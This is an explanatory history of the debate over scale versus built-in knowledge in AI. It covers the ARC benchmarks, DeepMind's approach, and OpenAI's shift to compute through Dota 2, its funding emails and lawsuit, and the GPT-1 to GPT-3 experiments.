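Brooks predicted that a network without convolution would have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, and that this would raise the compute needed for training by many orders of magnitude. The Vision Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2020, cuts a picture into patches and has no convolution between them. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on only ImageNet's 1.3 million images but, as *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On* recounts, reached the best results of its day after training on more than 300 million. So Brooks was right that learning the regularity takes far more data, but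 wrong about compute, at least at that size, because the largest Vision Transformer needed about a quarter of the compute of the convolutional network that Google compared it with.

The point about data has held up better. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* argues that Sutton's essay leaves room for human knowledge to enter through that text. Sutton seems to agree. In a September 2025 interview that Rogers (2026) quotes, he called language models "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Defenders of scale can answer that people wrote the web for their own reasons, so no one had to encode knowledge for each of the thousands of tasks the text serves. Brooks's total would have to include the work of writing that text, but the laboratory did not have to commission it.

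### Learning from little data

Max Welling, a machine learning professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied to Sutton in April 2019 with *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* He agreed that methods should be able to use more computation, but he thought Sutton had left out data. A flexible model can learn nearly everything by itself if it has enough data, but otherwise it needs assumptions from people to fill the gaps. Go is the easy case because self-play supplies the data. A self-driving car has no perfect simulator to practise in, and it will keep meeting rare situations unlike those in its training data. Welling expected that models describing how causes produce effects would cope better with those situations.

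Ilya Sutskever has used nearly the same point to argue for scale. In a remark that opens *Bias is the Absence of Data*, he wrote that most methods add nothing at scale because they are "extra training data in disguise". Both he and Welling can be right, because text was abundant and Welling's own principle therefore favours a simple model and a great deal of text.

In the sciences, data are often scarce. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which solved much of the protein-folding problem in 2020, learned from about 170,000 known structures and had considerable geometry built in. Nielsen quotes DeepMind's Danilo Rezende, who lists protein folding among the fields that progressed rapidly by combining domain knowledge with learning. But in 2024, AlphaFold 3 dropped much of that geometry and performed better. For models of the forces between atoms, *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential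 Foundation Models* (2026) still treats the choice between built-in physics and more data as open.

Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman approached the same problem from psychology in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), comparing people with DQN, DeepMind's program for Atari video games. In the game Frostbite, DQN scored less than a tenth as much as the human player, though it had practised each game for about 924 hours and the human for about two. Later versions came close to the human score, but only with the same amount of play as DQN. Lake and colleagues also noted that a person can switch at once to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, while DQN would need to train again.

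Lake and colleagues thought people learn faster because they start with a basic grasp of physical objects and of other people's goals. People also explain what they see by its causes, build new concepts out of old ones, and get better at learning with practice. Lake and colleagues wanted engineers to give machines these ingredients, though they left open whether children are born with them or learn them early. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar argument.

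Because that question is open, the scaling side can reply that pretraining might supply something similar to the years of experience of the world that a person brings to Frostbite. GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples was the first good evidence for this, because nobody had built that ability in.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that the field was measuring the wrong thing. Skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with built-in rules or with unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula is

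intelligence = average over many tasks of (value of the skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it has seen since. A system that needs less of either to handle equally unfamiliar situations is more intelligent. The formula does not include compute, though Chollet mentioned that one could add it.

He also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so specialist knowledge helps little.

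For several years, results on the test supported him. GPT-3 scored zero, and GPT-4o scored about 5 percent four years later. Then in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released harder puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025 and a set of small games with no instructions, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5, 95.8 and 100 percent on the three tests in November 2026.

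The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that every frontier model tested on the ARC-AGI-3 games by the spring had scored below 1 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At the other extreme of cost, Case and Danger built a puzzle solver with no neural network, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. ARC Prize's yearly contest, described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), falls between the two in cost.

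| Test | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (public puzzles) | Vakde's small Transformer | 44% | $0.67 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (public puzzles) | Case and Danger's symbolic program | 13.33% | $0.000035 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 (private puzzles) | Best contest entry of 2025 | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | About $10,000 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% | $26,098 |
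| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context features | 99.9% | $18,817 |

Chollet's side has lost ground even on efficiency. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people to work out an unfamiliar game. In one run with OpenAI's context features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The model was still expensive compared with ARC Prize's human testers, who earned about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Counting moves also leaves out what the model learned in training, which Chollet's formula would include under experience. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small and follow fixed rules.

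The result is hard to credit to scale alone. The last two rows of the table show the same model, and much of the difference between them comes from software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. But hand-built software can also be useless. One team in the 2026 contest added software to a model to generate and judge several possible moves, and ARC Prize found that the team's best run had all of it switched off.

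The contest now mixes both approaches. Entries must run offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard with four modest GPUs in twelve hours, and credits many complementary design and training choices. The entry also depended on an open language model that someone else had paid to pretrain and that has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3.

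### DeepMind and the weak scaling hypothesis

DeepMind was the largest laboratory with a programme of this kind. Demis Hassabis co-founded it in 2010 after a doctorate in neuroscience. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which he wrote with three colleagues, argued that the brain can suggest new algorithms and confirm existing ones, since an algorithm also found in the brain is probably worth more effort. DQN, for instance, stores its past experience and trains on it again, much as the hippocampus seems to replay recent events while an animal rests. The paper also listed abilities that were still missing, including an intuitive understanding of physics, learning from few examples, and planning by imagining what might happen.

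Hassabis has kept to this view while giving scale more weight. He told *Wired* in February 2024 that artificial general intelligence would probably need several more innovations as well as the maximum scale. Shane Legg, another co-founder, told Patel in 2023 that language models learn quickly within a prompt and slowly in training, but lack episodic memory, the memory for particular events that in people sits between those two kinds of learning. He expected architectural changes to provide it.

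Both statements fit the weak scaling hypothesis, but the name comes from Branwen, who was describing DeepMind from outside. He thought the company meant to replicate the brain module by module, with few surprises until it combined the modules. His description makes DeepMind sound more cautious about compute than it was. AlphaGo Zero was the biggest training run in OpenAI's 2018 survey, at about half the compute GPT-3 later used. DeepMind would use a lot of compute once it had a method that worked for a particular problem, but it did not expect that scaling up one such method would make all the others unnecessary.

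Some of the best evidence against that expectation came from DeepMind. In 2016, a year before his neuroscience paper with Hassabis, Matthew Botvinick and his team reported using reinforcement learning to train networks with a memory on a series of related tasks. The networks became good at learning new tasks, whichever architecture the team used, although nobody had designed them to. "It's something that just happens", Botvinick later said in an interview quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

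## Why OpenAI decided to spend on compute, 2017–2019

OpenAI's view was at first closer to DeepMind's than to the one that later made it famous. Elon Musk, the investor Sam Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". He added that big computer clusters were well worth having but mattered less than the people who would produce the ideas. By July 2017 he was asking for eight times as many GPUs and arguing that the right ideas would follow from the hardware.

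Emails and private notes record what the founders thought at the time. OpenAI published many of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) and other posts while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so the selection favours OpenAI. Its later accounts and court testimony from 2026 are weaker evidence, and in places they don't match the emails.

### Dota 2

A project to play the video game Dota 2 did the most to change minds. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character and sees only the parts of the map near the team's own units and buildings. A program that acts on every fourth frame makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, thought that reinforcement learning would need fundamentally new methods for games this long,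 because the benefit of a decision may appear only minutes later.

OpenAI began with a simpler contest between two heroes, using a bot that learned by playing against itself. In March 2017 an early version beat other programs but got confused against people. The team then randomly varied the heroes' health and speed during training, and the bot began to beat people too. On 11 August 2017 it beat some of the world's best players at this version of the game. The team had given it a special reward for "creep blocking", a trick in which a hero slows down the small computer-controlled units on its own side. Later a researcher left a two-against-two version training while he was on vacation, and it learned creep blocking without any such reward (OpenAI, *OpenAI Five*, 2018).

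OpenAI Five, the system for the full game, used the same algorithm, PPO, at a larger scale. By June 2018 it ran on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores and played 180 years of games against itself every day. Reinforcement learning programs usually count distant rewards for less than immediate ones. In the longest setting tested in the original PPO paper, a reward lost half its value if it was half a second away. OpenAI Five's training extended this to five minutes. OpenAI wrote that the system had learned to plan this far ahead "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations". This statement is good evidence of what persuaded the laboratory, because its researchers wrote it before the project had succeeded and admitted that they had been wrong.

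That August OpenAI Five lost two show matches against professionals at the game's world championship. OpenAI kept training it, and on 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) put the total training compute at 770 petaflop/s-days, give or take 50, or about two-fifths of AlphaGo Zero's. The system, an LSTM with 159 million parameters, had trained for 180 days over ten months. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, or 99 percent excluding the 3,140 wins in which people had abandoned the game.

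The match, however, used a restricted version of the game. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five could play only 17. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once, and the bots bought items according to hand-written rules. In December 2018, Altman had told Musk that the final match would be unrestricted.

The bots also read the state of the game directly, as about 16,000 numbers, while people had to look at a screen and click around the map to find some of the same information. Berner and colleagues answered that they wanted to study strategy, not vision, and that drawing every frame would have required many times more compute. The bots' reaction time had been 80 milliseconds in June 2018, but by then it was 217, not much faster than a typical human's 250. These objections weaken the comparison with human players more than they weaken the evidence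 about scale, because OpenAI Five kept improving through ten months of training under the same kind of restrictions.

A second training run complicates the case for scale even more. During the ten months, the team changed the network or the game more than twenty times, using a technique they called surgery to carry over what the old network had learned. They then trained a new network from scratch with the final design. It used only 150 petaflop/s-days and won over 98 percent of its games against the original. Most of the original compute had therefore gone into training while the team was still working out what to build. Extra hardware also brought diminishing returns. In smaller tests, making each batch of training data eight times as large sped up early training only about 2.5 times, and using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning.

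### The emails of 2017 and 2018

On 12 June 2017, two months before the first Dota victory, Sutskever wrote to Musk to argue for more computers. He said that a large cluster used to help a laboratory run many experiments at once, which he considered a small advantage, so a university group could still compete with Google. Now researchers could combine hundreds of GPUs to run a single experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. He estimated that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, which is close to the opposite of the argument for many small trials. He asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months, and the next morning Musk replied that they should find the "least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

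A month later Sutskever argued at greater length that the speed of hardware limits what researchers can discover. He wrote that the models behind past breakthroughs had usually taken seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were trying, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. He compared computers to particle accelerators, which don't produce physics by themselves, though cleverness can't make up for one that is too small.

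In July 2017 Sutskever still thought several key ideas were missing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could learn to do most of what people can. These included how to use what a system has learned about one thing to learn another, and how to make it curious. But he thought that with enough hardware, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". This view differs substantially from the strong scaling hypothesis, because he wanted compute largely to find new algorithms. He expected to find them by having programs compete in simulated worlds, and the plan did not include predicting text.

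He proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. The hardware would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. After that, hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, though he thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. In the same email, he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that his team would solve adversarial examples (images altered to fool a network) by the end of August. Neither happened on time, but his belief that more hardware would help proved more accurate.

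Musk called the August victory "the triggering event" for the next step, a for-profit company that could raise more money. Both sides wanted the company but disagreed about who would control it. According to a message from 4 September 2017, Musk insisted on 50 to 60 percent of the shares. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had wanted 90 percent (Al Jazeera, *Sam Altman says Elon Musk wanted 90 percent of OpenAI*, 2026). On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the terms could give Musk absolute control over AGI, and Musk ended the talks within ten minutes.

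In the same letter, the two men admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, so by their own account the need for compute was not their only motive for wanting a for-profit company.

In private notes from November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman described a smaller need for money than OpenAI's later statements did. He wrote that the laboratory needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He expected fundraising to be much easier after the robot hand and the five-player Dota bot. He also recorded Musk's warning that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion OpenAI would eventually need.

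OpenAI's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) stated that the founders had realised in early 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". The documents from 2017 support a need for billions, but not billions per year. Sutskever's $10 billion figure was a total, and his request for the coming year was under $20 million.

In January 2018, a month before he left OpenAI, Musk wrote that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied with a plan for custom chips, a massive data centre and a software team. He wanted OpenAI to try to remain a nonprofit, but he reported that the people he had approached were much keener to invest than to donate.

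On 17 December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. On 26 December Musk wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the probability of OpenAI being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%". He said that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions per year immediately. Musk wanted OpenAI to spend far faster than it planned, though he no longer intended to pay for it.

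### "AI and Compute"

OpenAI made a public case for the importance of compute in May 2018, nearly a year after Sutskever's emails, so this was not what had persuaded the founders. *AI and compute*, the post that also supplied the estimates for AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, as is usual for computer chips, it would have grown sevenfold.

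The post reported the compute used to train each model, which OpenAI thought was the best guide to how powerful the leading models were. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the arithmetic operations directly. Otherwise it estimated the total from the number of chips, their speed and the length of training. For AlexNet the two methods differ by less than a tenth. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend that covers a factor of 300,000.

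The choice of examples matters more, because OpenAI picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. The trend therefore describes the projects that used the most compute, not typical research. It also doesn't measure how much results improved. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that the same numbers could be bad news, because if compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit of it had achieved less than they thought. He noted that in fields such as drug development, people usually treat fast-rising research spending as a reason to worry about future progress.

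The growth was also expensive. OpenAI wrote that most of it came from researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and that cost would eventually limit this. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated when that would happen. The compute used in the largest experiment was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the experiment's cost would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from roughly $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, the cost would reach $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in around four years. A government willing to spend 1 percent of US GDP could sustain the trend for five or six years, and much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four more. Brockman had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to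 last another five years, which Carey considered bold.

Growth fell below the trend sooner than either of them expected. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 note, found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated that a model on the trend line would have used about 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out, over five times what GPT-3 used, and that by 2026 such a model would cost more than the entire US GDP.

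But the slower growth was still very fast. CNAS's *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) puts the increase in training compute over 13 years at a factor of 350 million, which works out to one doubling every five and a half months. The critics were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last, and a laboratory that had planned its budget around it would have overestimated its rivals. But OpenAI's decision depended only on the weaker claim that large training runs would keep getting much larger, which held up.

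### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's $1 billion

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors and give its employees a share of the profits. OpenAI said it would need to spend billions of dollars in the coming years on computing and on attracting staff. The nonprofit governed the new company and would receive any profit above a cap, which was set at 100 times the investment for the first investors. The cap was a compromise, and it would limit returns only if the company became enormously successful.

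Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, about seven times what the nonprofit ever raised in donations. OpenAI puts those donations at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. In return for the investment, OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, so some of the money would come back to Microsoft as payment for computing. The two companies also agreed to build supercomputers together.

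The two companies had worked together before. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces terms from September 2016 under which Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that the company could no longer afford such discounts once the bill started rising, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. An investment that might earn a return was easier to accept. Nadella's explanation fits Brockman's email of January 2018, in which Brockman reported finding more interest in investing than in giving.

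In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. At the trial in Oakland, Sutskever testified on 11 May 2026 that OpenAI had needed a great deal of money because it wanted a computer on the scale of the human brain. He said donations had brought some success, but the consensus was to create a for-profit. Asked what more computing had done for OpenAI, he compared it to the difference between an ant and a cat, and said, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." Sutskever had left OpenAI in 2024 and was no longer on good terms with Altman, which makes his support more credible, but he also owned about $7 billion of the company's shares.

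Altman testified the next day and denied that he had stolen a charity (Ruwitch, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). On 18 May the jury sided with OpenAI after less than two hours. The defence had argued that Musk knew about and supported the plans for a for-profit, and that he sued too late (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. The jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI could have paid for its computers in some other way.

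### OpenAI's other bets

Scale was one of several approaches OpenAI was trying, and even its compute-heavy projects had mixed results. In December 2016 it released Universe, a collection of more than a thousand games, websites and other programs. An agent would see the same pixels as a person and act through a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped that practice on so many tasks would produce general skills. But the programs ran in real time, which made training slow, and random clicking rarely earned a reward. OpenAI dropped Universe and moved to a library of older video games that ran much faster. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe, has since said it came far too early, because an agent needs the knowledge in a language model before it can learn much from using a computer.

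Evolution strategies seemed to suit a laboratory with many processors. The method tests many copies of a network, each with small random changes to its parameters, then shifts the original's parameters towards the changes that scored best. The processors need to exchange very little information, so adding more is easy. In March 2017 OpenAI used the method on 1,440 processor cores to teach a simulated human figure to walk in ten minutes. The Dota team considered evolution strategies and several other methods early on, but chose PPO because it was the first to show any learning.

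The robot hand was the bet that OpenAI's leaders mentioned most often alongside Dota. In June 2017 Sutskever promised that within six months it would solve a Rubik's Cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of Chinese balls. In 2018 the hand learned to turn a block to a chosen position, using the same training system as OpenAI Five. In October 2019 it solved a Rubik's Cube, with an ordinary program working out the moves and a neural network controlling the fingers. The network had trained in simulations that varied conditions such as the cube's size and the friction. The hand succeeded in 20 percent of attempts at the hardest scrambles and 60 percent at easier ones.

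OpenAI later closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, said in 2021 that a lack of data had held the work back. The robot hand project had plenty of compute and used a method that had worked in Dota, but its simulation only approximated a real hand, while the Dota system could train in the game itself.

In his December 2018 update to Musk, Altman discussed Dota and the robot hand before mentioning that OpenAI was also "making fast progress on language". He hoped that within a year its models could write short stories and hold a good conversation.

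## The experiments in language modelling, from 2017 to GPT-3

The language models that Altman mentioned near the end of his update came from a much smaller project than Dota. The project's first paper, in April 2017, had three authors and described a network trained on four GPUs. Three years later, the GPT-3 paper had 31 authors. In each of the four experiments, OpenAI trained a network to predict the next piece of a text and then tested what else it had learned.

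### The sentiment neuron, April 2017

By 2017 researchers routinely reused image networks trained on labelled photographs, but they had nothing as good for sentences. Networks that learned from raw text still performed worse than networks that learned from labelled examples of the task. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) suspected that the earlier networks were too small and that their training text, usually novels, had little in common with the product reviews in the tests.

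They therefore trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, or 38 billion bytes of text. The network was a variant of the LSTM called a multiplicative LSTM, with one layer of 4,096 units and about 82 million parameters. It read one byte (usually one character) at a time and predicted the next. They chose this design by training smaller candidates first, because searching at full size would have taken too much computation. The main run took about a month on four GPUs. It used roughly 0.2 petaflop/s-days of compute, assuming six operations per parameter for each byte, the rule OpenAI later used for GPT-3.

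They then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal state to judge whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. It was right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 90.2 percent for the previous best system, which combined 30 models. A few hundred labelled sentences were enough to beat every earlier result. When they looked for the reason, they found a single unit that tracked sentiment. On a set of longer film reviews, that unit alone gave 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 92.9 percent for all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at a positive value, the network wrote favourable reviews.

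The network was trained without sentiment labels, so this was early evidence that predicting text can teach a network something about what the text means. But the result was narrow. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point with ten thousand times as many labelled examples, and a method based on counting short phrases did slightly better. The network was also poor at judging how close two picture captions are in meaning. Radford and colleagues attributed much of this to training only on product reviews.

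### GPT-1, June 2018

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues tested whether one pretrained network could beat systems designed for particular tasks. They replaced the LSTM with a 12-layer Transformer of 117 million parameters and trained it for 100 passes over more than 7,000 unpublished books, which contain long stretches of continuous text.

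They then fine-tuned it separately for each task, adding one small output layer and rewriting the task as a single string of text. For a multiple-choice question, they joined the passage and the question to each possible answer and compared the scores. The model set records on 9 of 12 datasets. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, accuracy rose from 77.6 to 86.5 percent.

In two further tests, GPT-1's average score on eight tasks fell by 14.8 points without pretraining and by 5.6 points when an LSTM replaced the Transformer. Both differences come from changes of method, so GPT-1 is a better example of algorithm-first research than of scaling.

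OpenAI listed the model's compute requirements as a drawback, because pretraining took a month on eight GPUs, while many earlier systems had trained on one. The total, estimated by the same rule as before, was about 1 petaflop/s-day.

A short experiment at the end of the paper pointed to the next step, using the network without fine-tuning. To classify a review, Radford and colleagues added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the network gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. Methods like this worked steadily better as pretraining went on.

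### GPT-2, February 2019

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, dropped fine-tuning. Web pages contain many tasks with their answers, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation, so a model that predicts such pages well should learn to do the tasks. They needed varied text, so they collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. The resulting dataset, WebText, had about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. It was only slightly larger than the Amazon reviews but covered far more subjects.

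OpenAI's researchers kept the architecture nearly the same as GPT-1's. They moved the normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and scaled down some of the starting parameters. They also doubled the context, the amount of text the model can use at once, to 1,024 tokens. They trained four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and named the largest GPT-2. The paper does not report the compute or the number of passes through WebText. One pass would have taken GPT-2 about 1 petaflop/s-day.

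GPT-2 beat the previous best results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. On the Penn Treebank, the model in the 2014 dropout paper had reached a perplexity of 78.4 after training on text from the same collection. Without that training, the smallest of the four new models scored 65.9 and GPT-2 scored 35.8.

GPT-2 was much weaker at other tasks. It correctly answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions, while the best systems, which could look things up, answered 30 to 50 percent. Its summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. But the smallest model had answered no more than 1 percent of the factual questions, so size helped. GPT-2 still underfitted WebText, meaning it had not learned all it could from the data, and Radford and colleagues noted that its predictions were still improving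 with more training.

### GPT-3, May 2020

GPT-2 could sometimes identify which task to perform from the text in its prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether this ability improves with model size.

A user gives the model a task by writing a prompt, which the model continues. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as "Translate English to French: cheese =", which the model should continue with "fromage". A few-shot prompt also contains solved examples, such as "sea = mer, bread = pain", before "cheese =". Brown and colleagues usually gave between 10 and 100 examples. Unlike fine-tuning, prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model keeps nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone. The GPT-2 team had already used example pairs for translation, with poor results.

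Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. They kept GPT-2's design, except that every other layer could attend only to nearby tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, the total for the largest model, GPT-3, is

6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 operations,

or 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

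Preparing GPT-3's training data took more new work than designing its architecture. Brown and colleagues cut 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to 570 gigabytes by removing near-duplicates and using a classifier to favour pages resembling WebText. They then added books, Wikipedia and a larger version of WebText. During training, they used the Wikipedia text 3.4 times on average but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

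| | Sentiment neuron | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task | Predict the next byte | Predict the next token | Predict the next token | Predict the next token |
| Architecture | LSTM, 1 layer | Transformer, 12 layers | Transformer, 48 layers | Transformer, 96 layers |
| Main change of method | – | Transformer; fine-tuning | Normalisation moved; no fine-tuning | Some attention limited to nearby tokens |
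| Parameters | 82 million | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 38 GB of reviews | About 1 billion words of books | 40 GB of web pages | About 500 billion tokens, 300 billion used |
| Batch | 33,000 bytes | 33,000 tokens | 524,000 tokens | 3.2 million tokens |
| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | About 0.2 | About 1 | Not reported | 3,640 |

The method changed most between the first two experiments, while the number of parameters grew by less than 50%. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, the architecture hardly changed, but the number of parameters grew 1,500-fold and compute grew several thousandfold.

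### How few-shot accuracy changed with size

The next table gives few-shot accuracy in percent for four of the eight models. In LAMBADA, the model has to guess the last word of a passage, which usually requires having read all of it. In TriviaQA, it has to answer trivia questions from memory. In ANLI, it has to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, using examples chosen to fool language models. The ANLI figures are for the first round, where guessing gives about 33 percent.

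| Parameters | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 32.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 57.0 | 32.1 | 4.5 | 32.5 |
| 13 billion | 81.3 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 33.3 |
| 175 billion | 86.4 | 71.2 | 100.0 | 36.8 |
| Best earlier system | 68.0 | 68.0 | – | 73.8 |

TriviaQA scores rose fairly steadily, by about 25 points for each of the first two tenfold increases in model size. Addition scores did not, and a laboratory that had stopped at 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2, could reasonably have concluded that such models cannot learn to add. On ANLI, a thousandfold increase in size raised scores by less than five points.

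GPT-3 also did badly on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 49.4 percent, no better than chance, and several rewordings of the prompt didn't help. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was often weak at comparing two pieces of text. Models of every size failed to reverse the letters of a word, perhaps because they process text as tokens, which are often whole words, rather than as letters.

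The easiest result to understand came from a test in which about 80 people per model tried to tell 200-word news articles written by the model from real ones. They were right 76 percent of the time with the smallest model and 52 percent with GPT-3, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

GPT-3's training text came from the web, so it may have included answers to the test questions. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove the test questions, but a bug in their filter left some in, and training the model again would have cost too much. A group working with one-day runs on a single GPU would have started over. The GPT-3 team instead scored the uncontaminated questions separately. About 43 percent of the LAMBADA passages overlapped with the training text, but without them GPT-3 still scored 86.0 percent. For three-digit addition, they found only 17 of 2,000 test problems in the training text.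 The bug therefore doesn't explain these results, though scores on a few other tests dropped by several points without the overlapping questions.

### What made the runs possible besides money

To train GPT-3 in a reasonable time, OpenAI had to spread the work over many chips. The Transformer made this easier because, unlike an LSTM, it can process every token of a training passage at once. GPT-3 was also too big for any one GPU, since its parameters alone take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. OpenAI therefore split the layers among GPUs and divided the large matrix multiplications inside each layer.

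Another way to use more chips is to enlarge the batch and give each chip a share of it. But updates have to happen one after another, and at some point a bigger batch stops making each update more useful. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei worked out where that point lies.

The gradient is the list of corrections that would lower the loss fastest. A batch gives only an estimate of the true gradient, because each example pulls the parameters in a slightly different direction. Averaging over more examples reduces this noise. With a batch of B examples, the best possible improvement from one update is

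improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + N/B)

where N is the gradient noise scale. In a simplified form, N is the sum of the variances of the individual corrections across examples, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. So N is large when examples disagree a lot compared with the direction they share.

If the batch is a tenth of N, an update achieves 9 percent of the maximum improvement. Doubling the batch raises this to 17 percent, so using twice as many chips makes training almost twice as fast. If the batch is ten times N, doubling it raises the improvement only from 91 to 95 percent, and most of the extra compute is wasted. A batch equal to N is a compromise that takes about twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples.

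The derivation uses several simplifications that McCandlish and colleagues called unfounded. They therefore tested it on eight tasks, including image recognition, language and Dota, and found that N predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. Useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet to millions of game steps for Dota. They also found that N grows during training as the loss falls, and that it depends on model size mainly because larger models reach a lower loss.

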